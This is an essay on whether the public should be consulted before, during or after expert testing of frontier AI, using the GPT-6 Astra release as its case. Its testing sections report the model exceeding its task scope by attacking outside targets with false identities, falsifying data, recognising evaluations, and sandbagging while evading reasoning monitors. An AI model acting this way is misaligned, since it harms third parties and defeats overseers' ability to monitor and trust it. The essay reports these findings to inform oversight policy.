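# Should the public be consulted before, during or after technical evaluation of frontier AI?

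## The question, and what evaluation and consultation are

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before a company releases one, its staff and outside experts test what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and then someone decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That decision is partly a judgement about what risks people should have to accept, so some scholars, politicians and AI executives think the public should have a say. A separate question is whether to consult the public before the experts test, while they test, or once they have results.

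GPT-6 Astra illustrates such a decision. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the new model was its first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. When OpenAI's testers set it against 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, it also found and used two that nobody had reported. To measure the safeguards, testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking. It refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

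OpenAI delayed parts of the work for several weeks to strengthen its protections. It then concluded that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and released the model on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, also reports that Astra could sometimes evade the systems that monitor its reasoning when testers instructed it to.

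OpenAI could have consulted the public at three points. Before testing, people could have discussed which dangers to look for and how much danger to accept. The second point was during testing. In August OpenAI gave notice that Astra might reach the Critical level, and promised to work with governments, safety institutes and civil society on deploying such models. Weeks of further tests and repairs followed, while much about access and safeguards was still undecided. The third point was after the results, in the two days between the announcement and the release. By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI had acknowledged that its limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses on their own weak points. A hospital or a water company could therefore have had an opinion on that trade-off in September that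 it could hardly have formed in the spring.

### Evaluation, regulatory science and the release decision

Technical evaluation means expert testing and analysis of what a technology can do, what harm it could cause and how well its safeguards work. For frontier AI, much of it is a search for dangerous abilities. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR compares the policies of twelve developers. Nine of them set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. These most often concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Developers typically test during training, before deployment and again afterwards, so "before evaluation" and "after evaluation" are somewhat ambiguous unless they refer to a single round of tests on one model.

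Regulatory science is the body of methods and standards that regulators use to turn a test score into a judgement about risk. The FDA, the US agency that regulates food and drugs, uses the term for work on new tools and standards for assessing the safety, effectiveness, quality and performance of the products it oversees. The term had no official definition in 2011, when the Institute of Medicine gathered several in *Defining Regulatory Science*, but all of them combined science and policy for the sake of public health and safety.

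Drug regulators have had decades to build such standards, but frontier AI has few of them. Nobody can look up whether refusing 91.5% of hostile requests is good enough, and Astra's other protections make the figure even harder to interpret. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, with missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds at the top. A risk threshold is the level of risk above which a developer or a government will not allow a release, or will allow it only with further safeguards.

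The release decision is whether to make a model available, to whom and with what safeguards. OpenAI released Astra for general use, but not yet for advanced cyber work by most customers. In late September it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in its place on November 17.

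### The forms of public consultation

Public consultation, in the broad sense, is any organised way of asking people outside the developer, the regulator and the expert community for their views before a decision. Rowe and Frewer's *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* (2005) sorts methods by the direction in which information flows. In public communication, such as OpenAI's September notices, it goes from the organisers to the public. In public consultation, which they define more narrowly, it goes from the public to the organisers without dialogue, so the organisers collect opinions people already hold. In public participation it goes both ways, and discussion can change minds on either side. Rowe and Frewer list more than a hundred named methods, but these are often very similar, and four forms are enough for most purposes.

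An open consultation is one that anyone may answer. An agency or committee publishes questions or a draft, sets a deadline and reads the responses. The Commons committee did something similar in November 2026, when it called for evidence on Britain's part in a global convention on AI safety. Respondents select themselves, so they tend to be companies, campaign groups and people who already care a great deal about the subject. The organisers get arguments, objections and sometimes facts they did not have, but they do not get a measure of what the population thinks, however many replies come in. The Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, is an extreme case of open participation. Its participants were still volunteers, although it collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, according to *The use of public engagement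 for technological innovation* (d'Angelo, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021), a review for the British government.

In a survey, the organisers pick a sample, try to make it resemble the population, ask everyone in it the same short questions, and report the answers as percentages. Half of the voters in a poll reported by Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, said AI is moving too fast. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) reports that a majority in each of 11 countries wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom.

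Numbers like these are decent evidence of a general mood, but much weaker evidence on anything people have not yet thought about. Answers also change with the scenario. In the 11-country survey, demand for strict rules on workplace AI was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and it fell sharply when the losses were accompanied by new jobs. Surveys also go out of date, and the interviews for this one took place in spring 2024, more than two years before Astra.

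At a public hearing, officials or legislators listen in person to speakers who were invited or signed up. Most of those who come have spare time, a direct stake or an organisation behind them. The hearing produces a record of testimony. Officials can ask the speakers questions, which a written reply does not allow, but the speakers rarely reach a joint conclusion.

A mini-public is a group that organisers draw by lot to reflect the population. Its members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. People often call a small one a citizens' jury and a large one a citizens' assembly. The RSA, a British society for the arts and commerce, ran a citizens' jury on the ethics of AI with the AI company DeepMind. d'Angelo and colleagues heard in interviews that the jurors felt better informed afterwards, though nobody had formally assessed the project. A mini-public produces a short set of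 recommendations, with reasons, from people who have learned about the subject. But after days with experts, members may no longer think like the public they represent, and the group is too small to estimate reliably what percentage of the public holds a given view.

### Advice, votes and vetoes

None of these forms gives anyone the power to decide. Dean (2017), in *Beyond radicalism and resignation*, describes participation as a means to "influence and/or take policy decisions", but influencing a decision is very different from taking one. People who are heard give advice, which the decision-maker may reject. People with a vote, as in a binding referendum, make the decision under a rule for counting votes. A veto is narrower, since its holder can stop a release but cannot order one or redesign the safeguards.

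Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, included a government veto over AI models in a draft bill for US lawmakers. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the government could block a model that poses an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from human control. The public would hold this veto only indirectly, through the government.

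Experts often only advise, too. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. So people who want the public consulted about a release may be asking only for the advisory role that the company's own safety experts have.

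One reply is that the public already has a say through elections. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee holds that decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with the Government, accountable to Parliament. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, agrees, saying in remarks his office released in advance that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, trust governments less. They want a citizens' assembly independent of both national governments and the laboratories, and point out that Washington and Beijing both have powerful incentives not to slow down first.

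How much the timing matters depends on which of these powers people have. It matters a great deal for most forms of consultation, because they produce advice, and a company can easily ignore advice that arrives on the last day before release. By then it has built the safeguards, briefed its customers and picked a date. Timing matters less when people have a veto, because they can still stop the release that day.

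### What the public could be asked, and when

"Consulting the public on frontier AI" can mean asking any of at least five questions, which run from the general to the particular.

1. Whether to build such systems at all. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are debating this themselves. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian account of reporting by Axios, lists two of the options under discussion: keeping future models inside the laboratories, and halting the training of more advanced ones. Neither company has announced such a step for its whole next generation.
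2. Which harms to test for. Job losses appear on none of the twelve companies' lists of threats in METR's comparison, and unlawful discrimination appears on two. The 11-country survey suggests that people do care about jobs, although its designers built their questions around employment, so the answers cannot show that respondents would have raised the subject unprompted.
3. How much risk to accept. Anthropic's figure of 50 people or $1 billion is one possible answer. Organisers could ask whether it is too high, and what benefits would justify a higher one.
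4. Whether to release this model, to whom and with what safeguards.
5. What to do after release: widen access or narrow it, which incidents to make public, when to withdraw the model. For an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, much of this question falls away, because nobody can call the copies back.

The best time to ask may not be the same for all five. Mohr, Gibbs and Raman argue in *Which Publics?* that it depends on what a dialogue is for. An early ("upstream") dialogue suits organisers who want people to imagine a whole technological future and its alternatives. For views on a specific technology, a "midstream" dialogue may be better, once the technology has drawn attention and people can follow the science and the disagreements among scientists.

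This seems right for AI, though incomplete. People can discuss whether companies should build systems like Astra, or whether testers should look at jobs, without seeing Astra's test results, but they need those results to judge sensibly whether to release it. It is harder to say when they should decide the acceptable level of risk. If people set a threshold in advance, nobody can bend it to suit a particular model, but they may not know what a level of risk means to them until they see an example. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, makes a similar division in Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*: laboratories would share models for review up to 30 days before release, while questions about new economic models and human purpose would need deliberation across society.

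Models also come in series. GPT-6.2 Astra was released eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a consultation that came after the evaluation of the first model also came before the release of the second.

Organisers can put evaluation first and consult the public only after experts finish their assessment. They can put consultation first and ask the public before the technical assessment is complete. Or they can alternate between the two, using the results of each to shape the next round of the other.

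People disagree about when to consult the public because consulting early and consulting late each have a known drawback, a problem that scholars of technology call the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, the facts are missing, and Mohr and colleagues report the worry that a dialogue stays too abstract until the technology and the networks around it become visible. Later, developers and policymakers have committed themselves, and the public may be discussing something it can no longer change.

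Consulting the public late does not guarantee that people will have the facts about a frontier AI model. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that, under an executive order of June 2026, the US government is to have access to new models for up to thirty days before release, and that the White House intends to keep its review framework secret. De Mooy accepts that some secrecy is reasonable and points to export controls, where for decades the government published its thresholds, such as the bit length of encryption, but classified its methods of assessment. Doing the same for AI would let people argue about the threshold without seeing the tests.

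## How frontier AI releases are decided now

The developer of a frontier model makes nearly every decision about its release, mostly on evidence it produced itself. Outside experts test some models, governments get early access to some, and the public learns the outcome afterwards.

This is slightly at odds with ordinary risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists five stages that most approaches share: planning, identifying the risks, analysing them, evaluating whether they are acceptable, and reducing them until they are. Most standards also call for "communication and consultation" with stakeholders throughout these stages, though the stakeholders need not include the public. Ziosi and colleagues leave consultation out to keep their paper manageable. Apart from a few experiments, frontier developers seem to have left the public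 out of release decisions. OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra is detailed enough to show how that works in practice.

### Testing the model

OpenAI's staff looked for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. The company has two warning levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known threat. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous one, or carry out the whole process without a person.

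OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes one test for the High level, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The questions came from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning line at 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score, and Astra scored 55.78%. Astra passed the warning line on three of the four tests at this level, one of them only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, and OpenAI treated the model as High.

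The thresholds for the Critical level are less firmly established. OpenAI introduced three new tests. In one, the model has to predict how well newly found bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. OpenAI admits that setting a threshold for each test "is difficult". Its preliminary figures draw on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra reached none of these thresholds. The survey consulted specialists about which score should cause alarm, and most people would have little to add on that. But they might well have a view on how cautious the threshold should be when the specialists are unsure, which is partly a question of values.

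In a cybersecurity test, OpenAI gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, along with source code and standard tools, and told it to break in. Staff could intervene for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. Staff then found that the browser they had supplied lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the kernel took no more than 12 hours. OpenAI has not named either product because some systems may still have the flaws.

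Outside organisations also tested Astra. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether the model would stay within the limits of its task. It gave Astra hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where the internet seemed to be reachable by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the exercise. For instance, it invented false identities to get malicious code into an open-source project. When AISI prohibited internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Nobody was harmed, because other AI models simulated everything Astra interacted with. The result is hard to interpret because Astra often suspected that its surroundings were fake, and AISI does not yet know whether it would do the same to real targets.

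Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days to test Astra. In one exercise, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model either way, because the testing period was short and Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. AISI also ran short of time and could not complete some of its tests of how well monitors can track the model. Across the industry, outside evaluators' access before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days.

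So even the testers, the experts closest to the model, saw only Astra and their own results, while OpenAI saw everything and the public saw OpenAI's summary. OpenAI also showed selected outsiders some biological attack scenarios that it keeps from the public, and it brought 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists together for a two-day workshop on what a Critical model might make possible in biology. The workshop's format was quite close to a citizens' jury, but with specialists instead of citizens. It concerned future models more than Astra, but it suggests that OpenAI can fit a structured discussion with outsiders into its work when it wants their advice.

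### Thresholds, safeguards and the decision

The next step is to compare the results with the thresholds. In cybersecurity this takes judgment, because there is no passing score. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and somebody has to decide how many is "many" and what counts as "hardened". The evidence on Astra was mixed. Irregular, a security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts, however, had seen it break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI took the more cautious reading and classified Astra as Critical, which obliged it to strengthen the safeguards.

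Decisions about safeguards directly affect ordinary users. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse certain requests, and separate systems scan conversations and block dangerous answers. SecureBio tested the biological safeguards and found that they blocked 82.9% of the requests it thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. A biosecurity specialist and a biology teacher could accept these figures and still disagree about whether the trade-off is a good one.

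In cybersecurity the trade-off is much steeper. Defenders often write a small working attack, called a proof of concept, to check whether a flaw is real. In OpenAI's test, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proofs of concept with its default safeguards, and 92% for customers in Daybreak Blue, the company's programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI currently decides who is admitted to the programme, and therefore who gets most of the model's value for this kind of work.

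The release decision rested on an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership. The public received a summary that left out details that might help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold some of the report, but outsiders cannot check how much of the missing material was withheld for that reason.

OpenAI's leaders can also decide against a release. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Tom Duff Gordon, a policy executive at the company, told MPs that the decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra was evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously. It is some evidence, because scrapping a model is presumably expensive. But the company decided to scrap the model in the same way it decides to release one, and MPs heard the reasons afterwards.

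After release, OpenAI uses an automated system to monitor Astra's reasoning and actions. The system can pause a task that seems to go beyond what the user asked for. In some products, the user can then read an explanation and choose whether to resume, which is one of the few decisions in the process that OpenAI leaves to someone outside the company. Business customers can receive alerts about their own accounts. The system does not cover one of the interfaces that software developers use, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may miss misbehaviour or intervene only after harm has occurred. The public sees OpenAI's broader findings about Astra's behaviour only if the company publishes them.

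### What the public learned about Astra, and when

The first public warning came on August 7, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI published it within a day of reaching its conclusion, saying that it wanted to be transparent about a possible shift in what its models could do. It released the model four weeks later.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What it told the public |
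|---|---|---|
| August 6 | Concluded from several days of test results that it could not rule out the Critical level | It published the conclusion the next day |
| August 7 | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | Astra might be Critical, and government agencies and selected safety organisations would test it; no test scores |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run that it had paused | It reported the restart on September 1 |
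| September 1 | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient | The main cyber results, how often Astra refused hostile requests, and the plan to restrict advanced cyber work |
| September 3 | Released Astra | The system card, including the outside testers' findings |
| September 9 | Amended the system card | A lack of observed failures in alignment tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings |
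| September 22 | Corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions | The earlier tests had a faulty set-up |

OpenAI announced its judgement on September 1, but the public didn't get the fullest evidence until two days later, and some of it pointed in a different direction. The announcement described a test that tempted models to attack nearby infrastructure instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra never did. The system card, published on September 3, added AISI's simulated attacks on open-source projects, where Astra did much worse.

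The card also showed how far Astra could evade monitors that read its reasoning. In one experiment, testers told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it tried this unprompted. It adds that Astra respected restrictions better than the previous model in the company's alignment tests. The finding also matters for tests of dangerous abilities, because they assume that the model is trying.

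None of this amounts to concealment, because OpenAI had promised the details for launch day and its own temptation test measured something different from AISI's simulation. But someone giving an opinion on September 1 would have had a more favorable picture than someone giving one on September 3, and the company had already decided by either date. The August 7 notice came early enough for advice to matter, but it included no scores and did not invite comment. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, which usually develops over years but here took less than a month.

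### What companies commit to in advance

Developers' published safety policies, often called frameworks, apply to models that may not exist yet, so they seem suited to early consultation. The public could comment on the limits in these policies before a developer has a finished model to defend.

For that to work, a framework needs to state a limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives each company a percentage score on every criterion, with quotations from the framework and the reasoning for the score. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

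Stelling and colleagues checked whether each company had defined a risk tolerance, which is the maximum risk it will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this. Their thresholds often use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measure. A company without a stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk, because it has to stop adding safeguards somewhere, but Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders have difficulty examining that level. For example, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but a person who thinks the remaining risk is too high has no figure to object to. A company would therefore have to write down its risk tolerance before the public, or even a regulator, could be consulted about it.

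Even a clear limit would do little if the company could set it aside. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto. Several measure risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its safety standards together. Some companies have weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why. If a citizens' jury helped set a threshold in spring and the company softened it by autumn, the jurors might not notice unless the company kept a public record of changes.

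The companies also have few people whose job is to object. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

These scores measure what companies have written down, which may be less than what they do, and they depend on the assessors' judgement. The criteria come from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores partly reflect how new the AI industry is. OpenAI's conduct over Astra shows how practice can differ from written policy. It did pause work and delay parts of the release, but at its own discretion, which is roughly what Stelling and colleagues worry about.

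### What the law requires

By the time Stelling and colleagues wrote, two jurisdictions had begun to require some of these steps by law. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which commits it to giving the regulator, the EU AI Office, a framework that meets certain criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

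Neither duty requires companies to consult the public. In Europe companies send their frameworks to a regulator, and in California anyone can read them. Outsiders can use the published frameworks in California to hold companies to their commitments, but how far depends on the wording. A company can hardly violate a promise that it "may consider" a pause, and Stelling and colleagues say it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

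The US federal government has focused on getting its own access to models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, runs voluntary testing. In May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Together with June's executive order, these agreements add a second group of experts to review models before release. They give the public no way to take part and, because the review framework is secret, less information than California does.

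Britain's well-regarded testing body, AISI, has no statutory power, and developers work with it voluntarily, according to Wired-Gov's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, which reprints a statement by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. British regulators cannot test a model before release or stop a release they think poses an unacceptable risk. The laws that could apply take effect mainly after somebody deploys a system, and they make its users responsible rather than its designers.

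Two parliamentary committees want to change this, and they propose different roles for the public. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned executives from the main laboratories, who said they would not release unsafe models. But the committee heard that companies apply different thresholds and that each judges for itself whether it has met them. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes the committee's proposal, which would divide what OpenAI did alone with Astra among three bodies. Ministers would set the limits using technical evidence from AISI, and a new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce them. The regulator could demand independent verification of a company's safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control.

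Under such a law, OpenAI's claim that Astra's safeguards were sufficient could have been challenged in Britain before the release. The committee's plan would have ministers hear from experts before deciding how much risk was acceptable, and the public would have its say through Parliament. This makes sense if ministers set general limits every few years. It is a less convincing way to consult the public about one model, since few voters will choose an MP based on how a minister handled a single release.

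ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a ban on uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, such as subliminal techniques and inappropriate profiling. The committee also wants a public consultation on the details of what to prohibit. People would be commenting on a rule while lawmakers were still drafting it, probably without any particular model in mind. They could tell Parliament that no AI system should manipulate people subliminally, but the company and, if Parliament creates one, the regulator would still decide whether a model like Astra should write exploits for a hospital's security team.

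## Value judgements inside a technical evaluation

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants AISI to supply the technical evidence and ministers to set the limits. That plan assumes experts can do their part without making value judgements, which are judgements about what matters and how much that test results alone cannot settle. If experts do make such judgements along the way, and the public is consulted only after the tests, some of the decisions will already have been made.

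### The case for keeping assessment apart from decision

The classic statement of this division of labour is *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, better known as the Red Book. It dealt with toxic substances, about which government decisions had become contentious. The Red Book distinguishes risk assessment, in which scientists estimate what harm a substance does and to whom, from risk management, in which an agency decides what to do about it in light of costs, law and politics. It recommends that agencies keep the two clearly distinct.

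An official who wants to approve a product then has less opportunity to pressure the scientists, and a scientist who dislikes the product has less opportunity to block it with a pessimistic estimate. The distinction also makes it easier to see what people disagree about. For example, two people can accept the results of AISI's simulation and still disagree about whether to release Astra.

The Red Book recognised that assessment involves judgement. Scientists who have tested a chemical on rats at high doses have to assume how low doses affect people, and the data often fit several assumptions. The Red Book called such choices "risk assessment policy" and recommended that agencies write guidelines for them. It also advised against moving the assessors into a separate organisation. A later Council report, *Understanding Risk* (1996), called for analysis and deliberation to inform each other.

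Safety cases, which the nuclear and aviation industries already use, in principle separate value judgements from technical evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. It states a safety objective and then presents evidence that the system meets it. In the paper's example, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 1 in 10 million. A minister or a citizens' assembly could replace that number without changing the evidence. The evidence also depends on value judgements, but these are harder to spot because they look like technical details.

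### Which harms, and in what unit

Evaluators first choose which harms to test for. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, object that developers leave out harms such as large-scale discrimination and the decay of democratic norms. Their first draft, from November 2024, covered only the malicious use of dangerous capabilities. They widened its scope after new policy proposals and a workshop with people from universities, industry, government and civil society, not because of any test result.

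Evaluations leave out other harms because they are hard to test for. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability thresholds are poorly suited to risks to fundamental rights, because those risks may not show up in a model's performance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly notes that the thresholds for deciding which developers a law covers favour whatever regulators can measure, even where that captures only part of the risk.

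Evaluators then need a unit. For cyber and biological risks, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose expected harm. For each type of attack they multiply the number of attempts per year (N), the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm from one success (h):

expected harm = N × P × h

They calculate this with and without AI, add up the differences across all types of attack, and treat the total as the harm AI causes. They then multiply this total by a factor for how available the model is. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public interface, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights.

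This would make different companies' limits comparable, but somebody still has to decide what counts as harm. The estimate of worldwide cyber harm that Anterola and colleagues use, about $500 billion a year, includes spending on defence and excludes stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth as much. Part of that gap is factual, since the FBI counts only the losses that victims report. But whether money spent on defence is a harm is a value judgement, and so is whether a dollar stolen from a hospital should count the same as a dollar stolen from a bank. Using expected harm also means treating a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths as equal to one certain death, which many people would not accept.

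The choice of baseline also matters. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers measure a model's added risk against baselines such as human performance, their own previous model or competitors' models. Suppose a company allows each model to be 10% riskier than the last. After ten such steps, every model has passed, but the risk is about 2.6 times what it was at the start.

### How much evidence is enough

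Evaluators eventually have to stop testing and draw a conclusion. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this step always involves a value judgement. A scientist never has complete proof of a hypothesis, so accepting it means deciding that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should require much stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

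Heather Douglas, another philosopher, extended the argument in 2000 to earlier steps in research. In one of her examples, pathologists examined slides of rat livers to find out whether dioxin causes cancer, and some slides were borderline. Classifying those as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while classifying them as harmless may leave people exposed. AI evaluators also have to classify ambiguous results. When OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as correct answers in a biology test, it cautiously chose to risk overstating the model's abilities rather than understating them.

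*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the idea of inductive risk to machine learning, using a challenge in which models had little success at predicting people's life outcomes. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, social policy may be less effective than it could be. If they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may waste money on algorithms that harm the people they should help. Weighing these two errors involves value judgements, even though the conclusion is a claim about knowledge and not a decision.

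A defender of the Red Book can reply that scientists don't need to accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let somebody else decide. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that it is right, which again takes a judgement about when the evidence is good enough. He has a point, but reporting a probability is still good practice, because a tester who reports "about 1%, and here is how often the test fails" leaves much more of the decision to others than one who reports "safe".

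Conventions for handling doubt can be cautious or permissive too. In a safety case, the system is presumed unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a safety margin in case tests underestimate a model or people get around its safeguards, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out. More demanding standards also take more work to meet. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, note that going from everyday reliability to the reliability of aviation takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence.

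### A worked example

Suppose that, before testing, a model has a 5% chance of having a dangerous capability. If the capability is there, the test misses it 20% of the time. If it is not there, the test raises a false alarm 10% of the time. Among 1,000 such models, the results would on average look like this:

| | Has the capability | Lacks it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean result | 10 | 855 | 865 |
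| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 865 models with a clean result, 10 have the capability. So a model with a clean result has a 10/865, or about 1.2%, chance of being dangerous.

Now somebody has to decide whether to release it. Let B be the value of the release and H the cost of the harm, in the same unit, and assume for simplicity that the capability is certain to cause the harm. If p is the chance of harm, release pays when p × H is less than B, or in other words when

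p < B/H

Someone who thinks the harm would be 50 times as large as the benefit has a threshold of 1/50, or 2%, so they release the model because the risk is 1.2%. Someone who thinks the harm would be 500 times as large has a threshold of 0.2% and withholds it. Both accept the test and the 1.2% figure. The decision changes when the harm is about 86 times the benefit, and the test results don't show whether the harm should be valued above or below that level.

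The two people also need different tests. The first would have withheld the model without any test, because 5% is above 2%, so the clean result changed the decision. The second would have withheld it whatever the result, because a clean result would satisfy this person only if the test missed the capability less than about 3.4% of the time, and this test misses it 20% of the time. Repeating the same test helps only if it fails for a different reason each time, and a model that recognises one test as a test may well recognise the next. Evaluators therefore have a reason to find out what people think of the harm before designing the test. If they find out afterwards, they may have already built a test that is too weak to change the decision.

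Evaluators can also change the threshold at which they flag a model as dangerous. A lower threshold catches more dangerous models but also holds back more harmless ones. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, include the ratio of missed dangers to false alarms among the value trade-offs in setting a threshold.

Real decisions are more complicated. B and H depend partly on facts, such as how many people an attack would kill. The benefit and harm also fall on different people. A developer gets the revenue from a release but bears only part of the harm, so its threshold is likely to be more permissive than the public's. Some people would reject the calculation altogether, because they think nobody may impose a risk of mass death on others without their consent, however large the benefit.

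### What public opinion cannot settle

The public's views matter for B and H, and for whether to weigh one against the other at all, but not for how often the test fails. Evaluators have to measure that by running the test on models that have the capability and models that lack it. Public opinion also can't settle whether a model has the capability. Astra would have broken into a browser even if every member of a citizens' assembly had believed it could not.

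Similarly, people can say that Astra's safeguards block too few dangerous requests or too many harmless ones, but a vote cannot change how many they block. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans draw a similar line between the technical and political sides of a dispute.

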